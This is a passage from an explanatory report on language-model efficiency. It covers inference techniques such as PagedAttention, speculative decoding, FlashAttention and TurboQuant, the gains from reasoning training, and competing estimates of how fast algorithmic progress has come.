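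A gain of around tenfold from a whole recipe is therefore plausible on code and technical text. But Fireworks checked only the rivals' scores, so the evidence about Magic's own model comes only from Magic.

### A short test for claimed gains

Five questions catch most of the errors in these cases.

| Question | Why it matters | Magic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone tune the baseline as carefully as the new method? | One learning rate accounted for a twofold "gain" over AdamW | The rivals are strong, but their developers had other aims |
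| Does the gain hold at several scales? | Muon's advantage shrank from 1.3 or more to 1.1 as models grew | Magic trained at several scales, but each rival supplies only one or two points |
| Did the comparison use held-out text from many subjects? | A different training mix can lower the loss on chosen subjects | Yes for private code and recent papers, though the headline figures cover favored subjects |
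| Does the method save time and money as well as FLOP or tokens? | Extra work per step can cancel a small saving | Magic gives dollar costs, which outsiders cannot check |
| Has anyone else repeated it? | Two careful benchmarks disagreed about Muon | Only the rivals' scores |

Nous Research's 2026 paper *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* reports training two to three times as fast in wall-clock time, a measure many papers leave out. For the first 20% to 40% of training, the model reads and predicts small groups of neighboring tokens instead of single ones. The comparison uses the same model design and optimizer, but the method's own developers ran it. In the run they show, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion weights needed 2 trillion tokens to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1.05 trillion. The method saves time by using almost twice as much text, which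 makes it a poor choice for a developer who is running out of text.

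## How much can be wasted when a trained model is run?

A chip that generates text for one user at a time can leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. This waste makes generation slower and more expensive but doesn't change the model's loss or the FLOP count. The best-known fixes have each let the same chips produce up to two to four times as much text. A model's ability can also be wasted when it fails at problems it could solve by working through them step by step.

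### Why the chip waits

A language model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip reads all of the model's weights from its main memory and uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Reading the weights takes far longer than doing the arithmetic.

The weights of a model with 13 billion weights, stored as 2-byte numbers, occupy 26 gigabytes. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the memory speed of NVIDIA's A100 chip as 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. At the lower speed, reading the weights once takes about 17 milliseconds. The 26 billion FLOP needed to generate one token take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.5% of the time.

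Reading a prompt is more efficient because all the tokens are available at the start, so the model can process them together and read the weights only once. Services get a similar saving during generation by batching, which means producing the next token for many users at once. In this example, about 200 simultaneous requests would keep the arithmetic units busy. But each request needs its own memory, and the chip runs out long before it reaches 200.

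### The key-value cache

A transformer relates tokens to one another through attention. In each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The layer compares a new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the tokens' values. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with different weights.

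The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. For each token, it takes up

2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. With 80 layers, 64 heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte numbers, this comes to 2,621,440 bytes. Many newer models instead let several heads share one set of keys and values.

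| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (one for each head) | 2.6 MB | 344 GB |
| 8 (each shared by eight heads) | 0.33 MB | 43 GB |

A model of these dimensions has about 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 gigabytes. Without sharing, the cache for one user's long document would take up more than twice as much memory as the weights. Sharing also saves time, because the chip reads the whole cache for every new token. Developers normally choose the number of shared sets before training, so operators can't simply turn on sharing later.

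Even short texts used to fill a chip's memory quickly. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OPT, an open model with 13 billion weights whose attention heads don't share keys and values. Its cache takes about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for its maximum of 2,048 tokens. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights leave about 12 gigabytes for the cache. That is enough for seven full-length requests, but keeping the chip busy would take about 200.

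### PagedAttention

Kwon and colleagues found that existing programs wasted most of even this small space. The programs stored each request's cache in one continuous block of memory, because standard deep learning software requires data in that form. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the programs reserved enough space for the longest possible one. A request that ended after 200 tokens still took up space for 2,048 tokens. Gaps between the reserved blocks were often too small for another request. Only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held the keys and values of actual tokens.

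PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. It assigns a block when a request needs one and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. Operating systems have long managed ordinary computer memory this way. Requests can also share blocks, for example when a user asks for several answers to the same prompt.

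A program that uses 20.4% or 38.2% of the cache memory could fit 4.9 or 2.6 times as many tokens on the same chip if it used nearly all of that memory. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, their program vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, FasterTransformer and Orca, with the same delay for each user. The model's answers did not get worse, because the stored numbers were the same.

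### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens, it has read its weights once instead of three times.

The checking rule preserves the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program always accepts a drafted "dog", because its probability is higher under the large model than under the small one. It accepts a drafted "cat" with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" then appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and "dog" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same as under the large model.

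The speed-up depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's drafted tokens. If it accepts each one with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, one pass of the large model yields an average of (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speed-up is 3.4/(1 + 4 × 0.05), or 2.8.

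*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google language model, over its standard software, without retraining the model. A survey, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), reports speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times for the original method on several tasks with Vicuna-33B, an open model with 33 billion weights. EAGLE, a later version, reached 2.1 to 2.8 times.

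These gains don't simply multiply with those from PagedAttention. Speculative decoding does extra arithmetic, including all the work on rejected tokens, and this adds little time only when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. PagedAttention makes larger batches possible, which leaves fewer units idle. A service that already runs large batches therefore gains less from speculative decoding than a single user does.

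### FlashAttention

Attention also wastes time moving data when a model is training or reading a long prompt. For a text of N tokens, each head computes an N × N table of scores. Standard software wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to convert the scores into attention weights, then wrote out the weights and read them back to compute a weighted average of the values. The chip has a much faster memory next to its arithmetic units, but on the A100 this holds only about 20 megabytes in total, too little for the tables of a long text.

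FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit into the fast memory and never writes out the whole table. Each score x has to be converted into a share, e^x divided by the sum of e^x over its whole row, but a block contains only part of the row. The program therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, the running sum of e^(x−m), and the running sum of the values weighted by e^(x−m). When a later block contains a larger score, m′, the program multiplies both sums by e^(m−m′) before adding the new block. At the end, it divides the weighted sum by the other sum, which gives the same result as the standard method, apart from rounding. In training, the backward pass recomputes the scores instead of reading them from memory.

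Dao and colleagues compared both methods on an A100 by running the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2 model forward and backward on texts of 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The new method did 13% more arithmetic but finished in less than a fifth of the time, so FLOP count alone would have made it look worse.

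The gain over a whole training run was smaller, because attention is only part of the work. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as it did with widely used software from Hugging Face and NVIDIA. BERT-large trained only 15% faster than the record in a public speed contest, because that baseline was much stronger and the training texts were half as long, which left less attention computation to speed up. When a trained model is run, FlashAttention helps mainly with long prompts. Generating a single token requires only one row of the table, and most of the data moved is then the key-value cache.

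### TurboQuant and its baseline

Operators can also shrink the cache by storing its numbers with fewer bits. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed by Google researchers. The method first treats each key or value as a point in space and rotates it in a random direction. After the rotation, the numbers follow a known bell-shaped curve whatever the original data looked like, so the program can round them to a fixed set of levels worked out in advance. A second version uses one bit per number to correct a bias that the rounding introduces when the model compares queries with keys.

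On a set of long-text tasks, a Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 50.06 both with the normal 16-bit cache and with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits. At 2.5 bits, its score fell to 49.44. KIVI, an older method, scored 50.16 at 5 bits. At 3.5 bits, TurboQuant therefore shrinks the cache 4.6-fold compared with no compression, but only about 1.4-fold compared with KIVI.

Google publicized the method in March 2026 in a blog post by Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), also titled *TurboQuant*. In the post, they claimed that the method cut cache memory by a factor of at least six and increased speed by a factor of up to eight, with no loss of accuracy. The sixfold saving came from a test in which a model must find one sentence in a long document. The eightfold speed-up applied only to computing attention scores, and its baseline stored keys as 32-bit numbers, twice the usual size. Shares of the memory-chip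 makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by 4.8% and 5.9%, according to press reports cited in Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*.

Researchers behind two earlier methods objected to the comparison and to the claim of novelty. Jianyang Gao wrote in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* that the Google paper had timed his method, RaBitQ, on a single processor core with a translated version of his program, while TurboQuant ran on an A100 GPU. He quoted an email in which one of TurboQuant's developers confirmed that RaBitQ ran on a single core. The published times for one set of vectors were 2,268 seconds for RaBitQ and 0.0013 seconds for TurboQuant. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) later compared the methods in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* and could not reproduce the published times. They found the two about equally accurate for cache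 storage at 3.5 bits, and RaBitQ more accurate at 2.5.

Ben-Basat and colleagues showed that the simpler version of TurboQuant is a special case of their 2022 method, with one scaling factor fixed at 1. Choosing that factor properly reduces the error by only 0.13% to 2.25% for lists of 128 numbers, the head size in the example above. Their method's advantage over TurboQuant's two-step version is much larger, often equivalent to more than one extra bit per number. Both groups are promoting their own methods, but others can check the calculations and tests behind their objections.

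Kurtić, Goin and Marques, engineers at Red Hat who had no rival compression method of this kind, tested whether TurboQuant helps in practice. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* reports their tests in vLLM on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights. They also tested plain 8-bit storage, which recent chips support directly.

| Cache format | Tokens that fit | Throughput | Accuracy |
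|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 100% | Baseline |
| Plain 8-bit | 2 times as many | About 100% | Almost no loss |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | Up to 3.4 times | About 75% | 1 to 4 points lower on most tests |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | Up to 3.7 times | 66% to 73% | Up to about 20 points lower on hard math and coding |

TurboQuant is slower because the program must convert the stored numbers back to 16 bits before using them, but it helps when memory is the bottleneck. When a 70-billion-weight model received many requests at once, the slowest users waited about 17 seconds for a first token with the 16-bit cache, less than 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and 1.3 seconds with plain 8-bit storage. 4-bit TurboQuant holds 1.7 times as many tokens as 8-bit storage but produces text more slowly.

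### The ceiling on these gains

A chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time, and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit. Going from 16 bits to one would cut storage by a factor of 16, and a method that already uses 3.5 bits could cut it by at most another factor of 3.5. Savings beyond these limits require a different method, such as storing fewer numbers or designing models that need less arithmetic.

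Some fixes are already close to the limit. FlashAttention-4, the version for NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips, reaches up to 71% of the chip's peak speed, so its best case could become at most 1.4 times faster. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on it by an average of 7.3%, though one of the operations tested became slightly slower. The original FlashAttention, by Dao and colleagues, had sped up attention almost sixfold. They also proved that no exact method can need fundamentally less memory traffic than theirs for every size of fast memory a chip might have.

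Compression has a similar limit. Zandieh and colleagues proved that with b bits per number, no method can guarantee an average squared error below 1/4^b of the vector's squared length. TurboQuant's error is at most 2.7 times this minimum. Since each extra bit lowers the minimum fourfold, a factor of 2.7 corresponds to about 0.7 bits. A perfect general method could therefore match TurboQuant's 3.5-bit error with about 2.8 bits, saving only another fifth. A method that exploited patterns in one model's keys and values might do better, because the proof concerns the hardest possible data.

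Large services already batch requests, so they have little left to gain from the idle 99% in the first example. It is still idle when people run a model on their own machine.

### Ability that a model does not show

Better software reduces the computation needed for the same answer, and better prompting or further training can improve an existing model's answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, then asked for the final result. With a version of InstructGPT, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set of school math problems, without changing the weights.

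The baseline model had to answer at once, which is a severe handicap because a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, about 350 billion FLOP with 175 billion weights. If it writes 100 tokens of working first, it can use 100 times as much computation on the problem, and each later token can draw on the earlier steps through the key-value cache. The phrase did not help on common-sense tests, where there was less to work out.

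In a 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from post-training methods, which improve a model after its main training run. These include better prompts, access to tools such as a calculator, and programs that choose the best of several answers. On the tests chosen, most methods improved results as much as using over 5 times more training compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times more. Methods that needed extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute for it. The estimates are based largely on results published by the methods' developers.

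Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make a model routinely work through problems step by step. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, this raised an existing base model's accuracy on a difficult math contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved results on some math and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The estimate is uncertain because laboratories usually change other things between models too.

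Researchers disagree about how much of this ability the base models already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. This suggests the training mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, although some of the base models' successes may have been lucky guesses.

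### How fast the gains spread, and what they cost

All these improvements except shared heads can reach existing models quickly, because nobody has to repeat the main training run. A user can try a new prompt the same day, and an operator can install new software such as vLLM on the chips it already has. Reasoning training takes longer, but DeepSeek reported that the run behind its math result took about 198 hours on 512 chips. That was less than 4% of the chip-hours it had spent training the base model. Testing and preparing problems also take time, so a new reasoning model is more likely to take weeks than days.

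The drawback of reasoning is longer output. A model with 70 billion weights might normally answer in 300 tokens but write 10,000 when it reasons. Each answer would then take 33 times as much arithmetic, and with shared heads its cache would grow from about 0.1 to 3.3 gigabytes. Heavy cache compression is a poor remedy, since the 3-bit versions of TurboQuant lost the most accuracy on this kind of long reasoning.

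A developer could instead train a larger model that answers directly. If reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in compute, a larger model that matched a reasoning version of Chinchilla would have about 220 billion weights and need about 5 × 10²⁴ extra FLOP of training. Each of its 300-token answers would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for a 10,000-token answer from the reasoning model. After about 4 billion answers, the larger model would have used less compute in total. Reasoning is therefore a way to get a stronger model soon with little extra training compute, but it can use more compute overall in a service with very heavy use.

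## Has efficiency come from a few large jumps or many small steps?

The best experimental evidence suggests that most of the efficiency gain in language models up to 2023 came from one invention, the transformer, whose advantage grew as training runs got larger. Most other changes to the learning method have each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for recent models, where better training text may matter more, and outsiders can check little of what the leading laboratories have found.

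### What the smooth estimates measure

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold efficiency gain for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, an average of 1.7-fold a year. The average doesn't show how large the individual steps were. Twenty-one improvements by a factor of 1.2 each would produce about the same total as one tenfold jump and two doublings.

For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with their losses on standard texts and fitted a scaling law in which the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D are replaced by "effective" values:

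N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A later model counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text, and the fitted constants a and b determine by how much. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

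Extending that pace from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, because they never saw even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Their formula also assumes steady exponential progress, so a jump would appear as a few years of ordinary growth. They also tried letting the rate change once, at a date they chose. The rates before and after that date differed sharply when it was the start of 2017, but only slightly for other dates. They had too few models to rule out smaller changes.

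Later studies mostly compare test scores instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where the two are equal. This lets researchers compare old and new models that never took the same test. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) picked fixed levels of capability and tracked how fast the compute needed to reach each one fell.

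Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the results.

| Study | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Test scores | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison of models | Test scores | 10 | 2 to 400 |
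| Scher | Compute needed to catch up | 16 | 2 to 200, around his own guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Loss on fixed texts mostly reflects the main training run, while test scores also reflect better-chosen training text and some of the tuning that follows. The rest of the spread comes from uncertainty. Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in his Epoch AI essay. He guesses that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also concedes a serious objection from Parker Whitfill, which is that the 2024 study assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

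These differences compound. Over six years, a factor of 3 a year multiplies to about 730, and a factor of 10 to a million. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. With the Rosetta Stone rate of 6 for algorithms, which it also cites, the product would be 22.5.

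### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the trend. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
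| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes, a newer way to mark where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

The gains overlap, which is why the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9 instead of 21.7. The overlap is even larger among the changes made after 2017. Reversing four of them together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, when the separate results predicted 3.55. That comparison used fitted scaling lines, but individual training curves gave a factor of 2.7, so the size of the overlap depends heavily on the method.

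Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test well on small models. These were a factor of 2 for the mixture-of-experts design, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Scale can account for most of the missing factor, because the transformer's scaling line is steeper than the LSTM's, with measured exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was a factor of 7.9 in the small runs, which extrapolates to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

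For 2023, they assume a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of the gains, so that every doubling counts equally.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
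| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues say the gap could come from things like better training text, small improvements they did not test, and errors in their exponents.

The result also explains how one jump can produce a smooth trend. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have risen every year even if developers had done nothing after 2017 except train larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage grew 63% a year for a modern mixture-of-experts transformer. The same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

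Using an earlier version of the study, Forethought put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the transformer. So a small laboratory with a fixed budget saw one large improvement and little else, even though progress at the frontier looked rapid and steady.

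### How far the numbers can be trusted

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and read 40 tokens per weight, so training it took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule. The 2023 figure extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the exponents would matter. If the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the lines still passing through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In a cruder test that also shifts the measured losses, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two big changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

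The total also differs between versions of the study. The version Forethought used gave more than 20,000, although for larger training runs. The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 6,930 for the period to 2023, and the latest version gives 3,360 for the same period. The share credited to scale-dependent changes only fell from close to 90% to 88%. The finding that progress was concentrated in these changes is therefore much firmer than the estimate of total progress.

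Another weakness is that the LSTM had a single recurrent layer, at most 384 units wide. At that width, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table that links tokens to internal numbers held 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million weights. The recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier text, had only about 1.2 million, and most of the arithmetic took place in the output layer. Kaplan and colleagues had already drawn wrong conclusions about model size from small models with this imbalance. It is hard to tell whether the imbalance makes the LSTM look better or worse here. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two recurrent layers, which gave a higher loss at every size and a shallower scaling line.

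Their texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably understates the transformer's advantage, since an LSTM has to compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. A 2021 study of speech by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found a steeper scaling line for transformers than for LSTMs, but several other comparisons found that changing the design hardly affects the scaling exponent.

Estimates of the transformer's gain differ accordingly. One comes from Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes their work.

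| Estimate | Where it applies | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 to 50 |
| Hernandez and Brown | English–French translation, against a 2014 design | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2017 compute levels | 77 |

Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain, but that number matches the translation result, which Ho and colleagues only quote. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is about 7-fold. In their formula, the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6% at every scale. If its advantage actually grew with compute, that term couldn't represent the growth, and part of the advantage could be attributed to the passage of time instead.

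The transformer was an unusually large step on either estimate. A sevenfold gain equals nearly two years of average progress, or about a fifth of the total since 2014, while a 352-fold gain is larger than all the other gains combined.

The mixture-of-experts design might be a third large change. The total of 3,360 assumes that it improved efficiency by a factor of 2 at 2023 scale, but one of the studies Forethought cites suggests a factor of 7, which would raise the total to almost 12,000. Progress would then depend even more on scale, but it would come from three large changes instead of two.

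### What laboratories count as a multiplier

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Many are small, about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and occasionally one is about 10x. He guessed that together they amounted to about 4x a year.

About eight small multipliers a year, or two medium ones, would produce that rate. A tenfold multiplier would equal about 20 months of progress at that rate, so rare jumps of that size would stand out but not make up most of the total gain.

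Steven Byrnes disputes this account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He takes Amodei to imply an efficiency gain of at least 3,000-fold in seven years and cannot find the improvements that would explain it. Leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates a gain of 2- or 3-fold from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold from five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps 2-fold from newer ones. Multiplied together, these give a gain of less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

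He suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers count the same gain twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between chips lowers that share to 40%. If its engineers raise it back to 60%, they may record a multiplier of 1.5. But the share has only returned to its original level, so anyone who also counts the new chips as growth in compute has already included that gain.

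One reader replied with figures that support part of this. Large training runs ran at 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022, 55% in one case in 2024, and 39% in 2025. Software tuning clearly took a lot of work, but it mostly kept pace with larger and faster machines.

The same reader objected that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, of which Gundlach and colleagues tested six. Many of the others appeared after mid-2023, and Hans Gundlach answered that his study deliberately stops there. The study therefore cannot settle a dispute about what laboratories find today. Another reader pointed out that small experiments might miss improvements that help only in large runs.

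The reader's best example was Gopher, a model from 2021. It matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, with about a tenth of their compute. No single method in Gopher's published description explains this. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books. Nobody has trained the rival designs on Gopher's text, so the advantage could come from either its methods or its data.

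Better training text may plausibly account for much of the recent gain. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million times more efficient than GPT-2, though the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better data, including text written by larger models, explains most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study of training text that claims a tenfold gain for its best collection but found most older web collections within a factor of 3 of one another.

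Scale alone also explains the latest evidence poorly. Early in 2026, Anson Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on Anthropic's private records by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it saw in late 2025. If progress came mainly from the transformer's gains increasing with scale, it should have sped up only when growth in compute did.

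Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, while Amodei can see results that his company does not publish. But the passage Byrnes quotes does not link any of the multipliers to a particular change, so outsiders cannot check for double counting. There is good evidence that the public improvements to the learning method since 2018 have been small, but much weaker evidence about the private ones.

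### Measuring against last year's method

Scale can inflate a measured rate of efficiency improvement, depending on the choice of baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain.

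It could instead train a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, which is a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the larger budget.

Davidson is interested in a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. In that situation, only the lower number would apply. He argues that the correction is probably small. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

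His point affects the two fast estimates differently. A study that spans a decade, from LSTMs to huge transformers, will include a large gain from scale. A company that compares this year's transformer with last year's will see no gain from the switch away from the LSTM. Amodei doesn't specify whether his factor of 4 comes from such yearly comparisons. If it does, Gundlach and colleagues' explanation of the 22,000 does not apply to it. Byrnes would then need a separate objection, and he offers double counting.

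### Two open records

Public contests and programs let us examine individual steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a small GPT-2 model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible. A reader of Byrnes's essay analyzed the records and found that training time fell roughly as the record number to the power −0.80 for the first twelve records and −0.53 after that.

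These powers give a typical step size. Since 12^0.80 is 7.3, the twelfth record was about 7.3 times faster than the first, or about 20% faster per record. The second power implies that the twenty-fourth record was 1.4 times faster than the twelfth, or only about 3% per record. The twelfth record used a faster way of computing attention, and an early group of gains included the Muon optimizer. One step of 9% came just from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that the program uses.

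The typical early step is the same size as Amodei's small multipliers, and the total came from many such steps. But a fitted curve hides how much each record improved on the last, and this analysis relies on a summary by Google's Gemini model. The contest also measures time instead of FLOP. Its model stays the same size, so a change that helps only in large runs would not win, and the contest would reveal few jumps like the transformer even if they existed.

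Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight chips, for $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 chips for a week. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, equivalent to halving every nine months.

That halving time is close to Ho and colleagues' 8.4 months, but the two figures measure different things. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, a better learning method 5, software tuning 2.5, and better training text 8, which multiply to 600. Without the hardware and tuning, the gain is 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. He did not test the split, and the factor for text would be smaller if measured by, say, loss on ordinary web pages, because nanochat learned from educational material and knowledge helps on the tests. Still, a 600-fold drop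 is possible without any single tenfold improvement after the transformer, which GPT-2 already used.

### Jumps in other algorithms

Elsewhere in computing, progress often pauses for a long time and then makes a large jump. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson examined 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, many families stagnated while others improved enormously. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families improved faster than computer hardware.

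The gains were larger for larger problems because the number of steps grows more slowly with problem size in the better algorithms. For example, a simple method of sorting a list needs about n² steps for n items, and a better one needs about n × log₂ n. The better method reduces the number of steps by a factor of n/log₂ n, which is about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million. The same discovery becomes more valuable as people sort longer lists, just as the transformer became more valuable as developers trained larger models.

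Nobody can yet calculate how much a new way of training neural networks will help at large scale before trying it, as anyone can for a sorting algorithm on a million items. A laboratory therefore has to train models at several sizes and extrapolate, or pay for a large run. Sanderson and colleagues surveyed past advances and found that the largest had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

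## How much room is left for another large jump?

The main reason to expect a lot of room is that the human brain learns to talk, reason and do skilled work from far less text than a language model needs. By a simple word count, the difference is more than 100,000-fold. The difference in compute is much smaller and may not exist.

### The brain's compute over a lifetime
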